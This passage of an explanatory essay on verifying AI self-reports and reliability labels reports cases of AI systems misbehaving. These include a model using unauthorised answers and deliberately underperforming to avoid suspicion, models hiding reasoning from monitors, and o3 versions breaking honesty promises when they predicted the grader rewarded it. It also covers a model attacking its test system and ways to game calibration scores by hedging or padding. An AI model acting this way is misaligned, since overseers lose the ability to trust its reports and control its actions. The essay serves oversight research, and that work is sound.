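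Sánchez's helper invented parts of his study's design but admitted it when he asked. A more serious case involves Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nothing in the finished work showed how the model had produced it.

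Models are also poor at describing how they generally behave. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models abstract descriptions of situations and compared what they predicted they would do with what they did. When the models were asked directly, the correlation was only 0.04. They also understated their harmful behaviour by about 19 percentage points on average. A standing assurance such as "I always open the sources I cite" is therefore worth very little without a log.

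Until recently, checkers could also learn a good deal from the reasoning that many models write before they answer, as with the chef's letter. In March 2026, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, which treated the models' lack of control over this text as a safeguard. By December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, had reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

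A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes how GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. No model tested earlier had solved problems that would take such a student more than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they had difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. AISI gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

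In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude that models will keep getting harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent.

A model could therefore weigh the arguments for eight o'clock without writing about them, or write that it had weighed them when it hadn't. Written reasoning can still show that a model's claim about its process is false, but reasoning that doesn't mention a shortcut is weaker evidence than it used to be that the model didn't take one. A log of the documents a model opened doesn't depend on what the model writes.

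### Training models to confess

OpenAI has also tried training a model to report its own failings. After the model answers, it receives another message requesting a "confession", which must list the instructions the answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention anything the model was unsure about. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty. The confession doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so a model that cheated keeps any reward it got for that answer and can earn more by admitting it.

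OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and ran tests designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of all answers, which by OpenAI's definition includes answers that broke no instruction. If the model had broken instructions in 22% of its answers, for example, it would have failed to confess one violation in five.

In the word-count experiment, the same weak model graded both the answers and the confessions, so the model being trained could have learned to fool it with both. The model did get better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more honest, until it admitted nearly every broken instruction. A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), argues that this happened because telling the truth is usually easier. Solving a hard task may be nearly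 impossible, but a model that has cheated on it can easily show how, and even a weak grader can verify the admission.

They also compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure. Training changed little when the model had behaved well. Results seemed to get worse on one test, in which the model had a reason to fail on purpose because developers wouldn't release it if it scored above 50%. In most of the apparent failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say why. A label could be incomplete in the same way if it marked some figures as estimates but left out that the model had skipped the sources.

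Confessions are less useful for mistakes the model doesn't know about. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, and Yona and colleagues conclude from the same research that the training doesn't carry over to invented facts. A confession may reveal that the model skimmed 11 sources, but not that it misunderstood the other three. The fixed format of confessions is another limit. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer honestly about what people ask and still omit what nobody thought to ask. When they gave an AI monitor confessions instead of the model's written reasoning, the monitor often did worse, though confessions helped in some tests.

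An admission can also be false. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four faults or biases, such as inventing citations, that nobody had trained it to have. It did so on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, compared with 0–2.5% for two Qwen models. A model may invent citations without being trained to, so some of these admissions could be partly true. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), a model that researchers had included only for comparison "confessed" to specific, sinister-sounding goals that matched nothing they had planted in any model.

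Another approach is to have a separate component report on the model's work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes an honest persona in an add-on that stays off while the main model writes its answer, so training the persona to be honest can't make the main model worse at its job. But the persona's reports are still unverified claims. If it reports that the model skimmed 11 sources, the checker should look at the log before accepting that.

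### Ways to cheat the tests

Once a company or website rewards good labels, a model can learn to earn the reward without becoming more honest, most simply by hedging everything. On the 2024 sincerity score, a model that never hedges gets about 0.5. A model that worded every claim as a 50% chance would be only 0.25 away from its own confidence on average, so it would score 0.75. That is higher than any model scored in the original study, though putting the same hedge on every claim doesn't help readers. A checker should therefore also test whether the hedges become weaker as confidence rises. In an accuracy test, labels should get credit only for doing better than the same label on every claim.

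Padding a report with trivial claims can defeat even that rule. Suppose a model writes a report with 20 disputable claims, labels them all 90%, and gets 12 right. The report's Brier score is 0.33, which is worse than the 0.24 it would have had with labels of 60%. The model then adds 180 obvious claims, such as that schools have pupils, and correctly labels them 99%.

| | Brier score of the model's labels | Brier score of one uniform label |
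|---|---|---|
| 20 disputed claims | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| The same claims and 180 obvious ones | 0.033 | 0.038 |

The padded report now beats the uniform label, even though its labels on the disputed claims are as bad as before. The checker can prevent this by choosing which claims to check from those that would affect a reader's decision, and by choosing them only after the model's labels are final. If the model picks the claims, or can predict which ones the checker will pick, it can label only those carefully.

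A model may also learn what its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. They then gave each copy a task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest with its supervisor.

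| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was very honest or very dishonest depending on which it predicted the grader would reward. These figures aren't for the o3 that OpenAI released, but they suggest a risk in training a model to write labels with another model as the grader. If the grader scores modest labels higher, the model may learn to label every claim modestly, even those it has no doubts about.

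Grading against an answer key reduces this risk, because tone doesn't affect whether an answer matches the key. For essays, where someone has to judge each claim, it makes sense to use several graders and hide the labels from them. A checker could also compare a model's labels when it expects an inspection with its labels when it doesn't. A large difference would suggest the labels aren't honest, but a small one would be only weak evidence that they are. Højmark and colleagues found that some models recognised their tests and gave the answer the testers seemed to want, so the researchers planted the beliefs through training instead of stating them in the prompt.

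A model that can edit its log can make any claim about its process look true, so the company that runs the tools, or another party the model can't reach, should keep the log. Even then, the log may be incomplete. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the testing system. The attempt set off a security alert, but a log of only the tools AISI had given the model might have missed what it did elsewhere. AISI also treats its counts of cheating as minimum figures because its monitor can miss cases.

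### Who could do the checking

Authors can do more to check a label than most readers can. A parent who used a chatbot to write the school report can look at which pages it opened, correct the label and publish the conversation. Readers can then check one or two sources. A website could require the conversation along with the label, which would give moderators better evidence than the unsupported assurances that failed on the Effective Altruism Forum.

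Accuracy and sincerity tests are too much work for a single post. Asking 20 extra questions about each of 100 claims produces 2,000 answers, which another model then has to compare. A university or an independent testing group could do this once for each version of a model and publish the results by subject. Tests of internal states require access to the model itself, so the developer has to run them or let outsiders in. Developers also hold many of the logs, but they have a commercial interest in favourable results, which is a good reason for someone else to choose the claims and repeat part of the test.

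AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as examining a system's actions, outputs and any other available evidence. AI can do much of this work, but AI checkers also make mistakes. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested automated searches for patterns in models' behaviour and found that, without statistical safeguards, 40–95% of the reported patterns were false. If an AI checker reports that a model exaggerates its reading of medical papers, someone should confirm the finding on new cases before publishing it.

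Some parts of a label can't be checked. If the report calls a nine o'clock start "fairer" and labels that 80%, no result will show whether the number was right. A checker can find out whether the model gives the same verdict each time, but not whether it reached the verdict for the reasons it gives. And if the model weighed the arguments without writing anything down, a checker can't confirm that from its log or its reasoning. The model should leave such claims out of the label, or at least put them where readers won't think a person has checked them.
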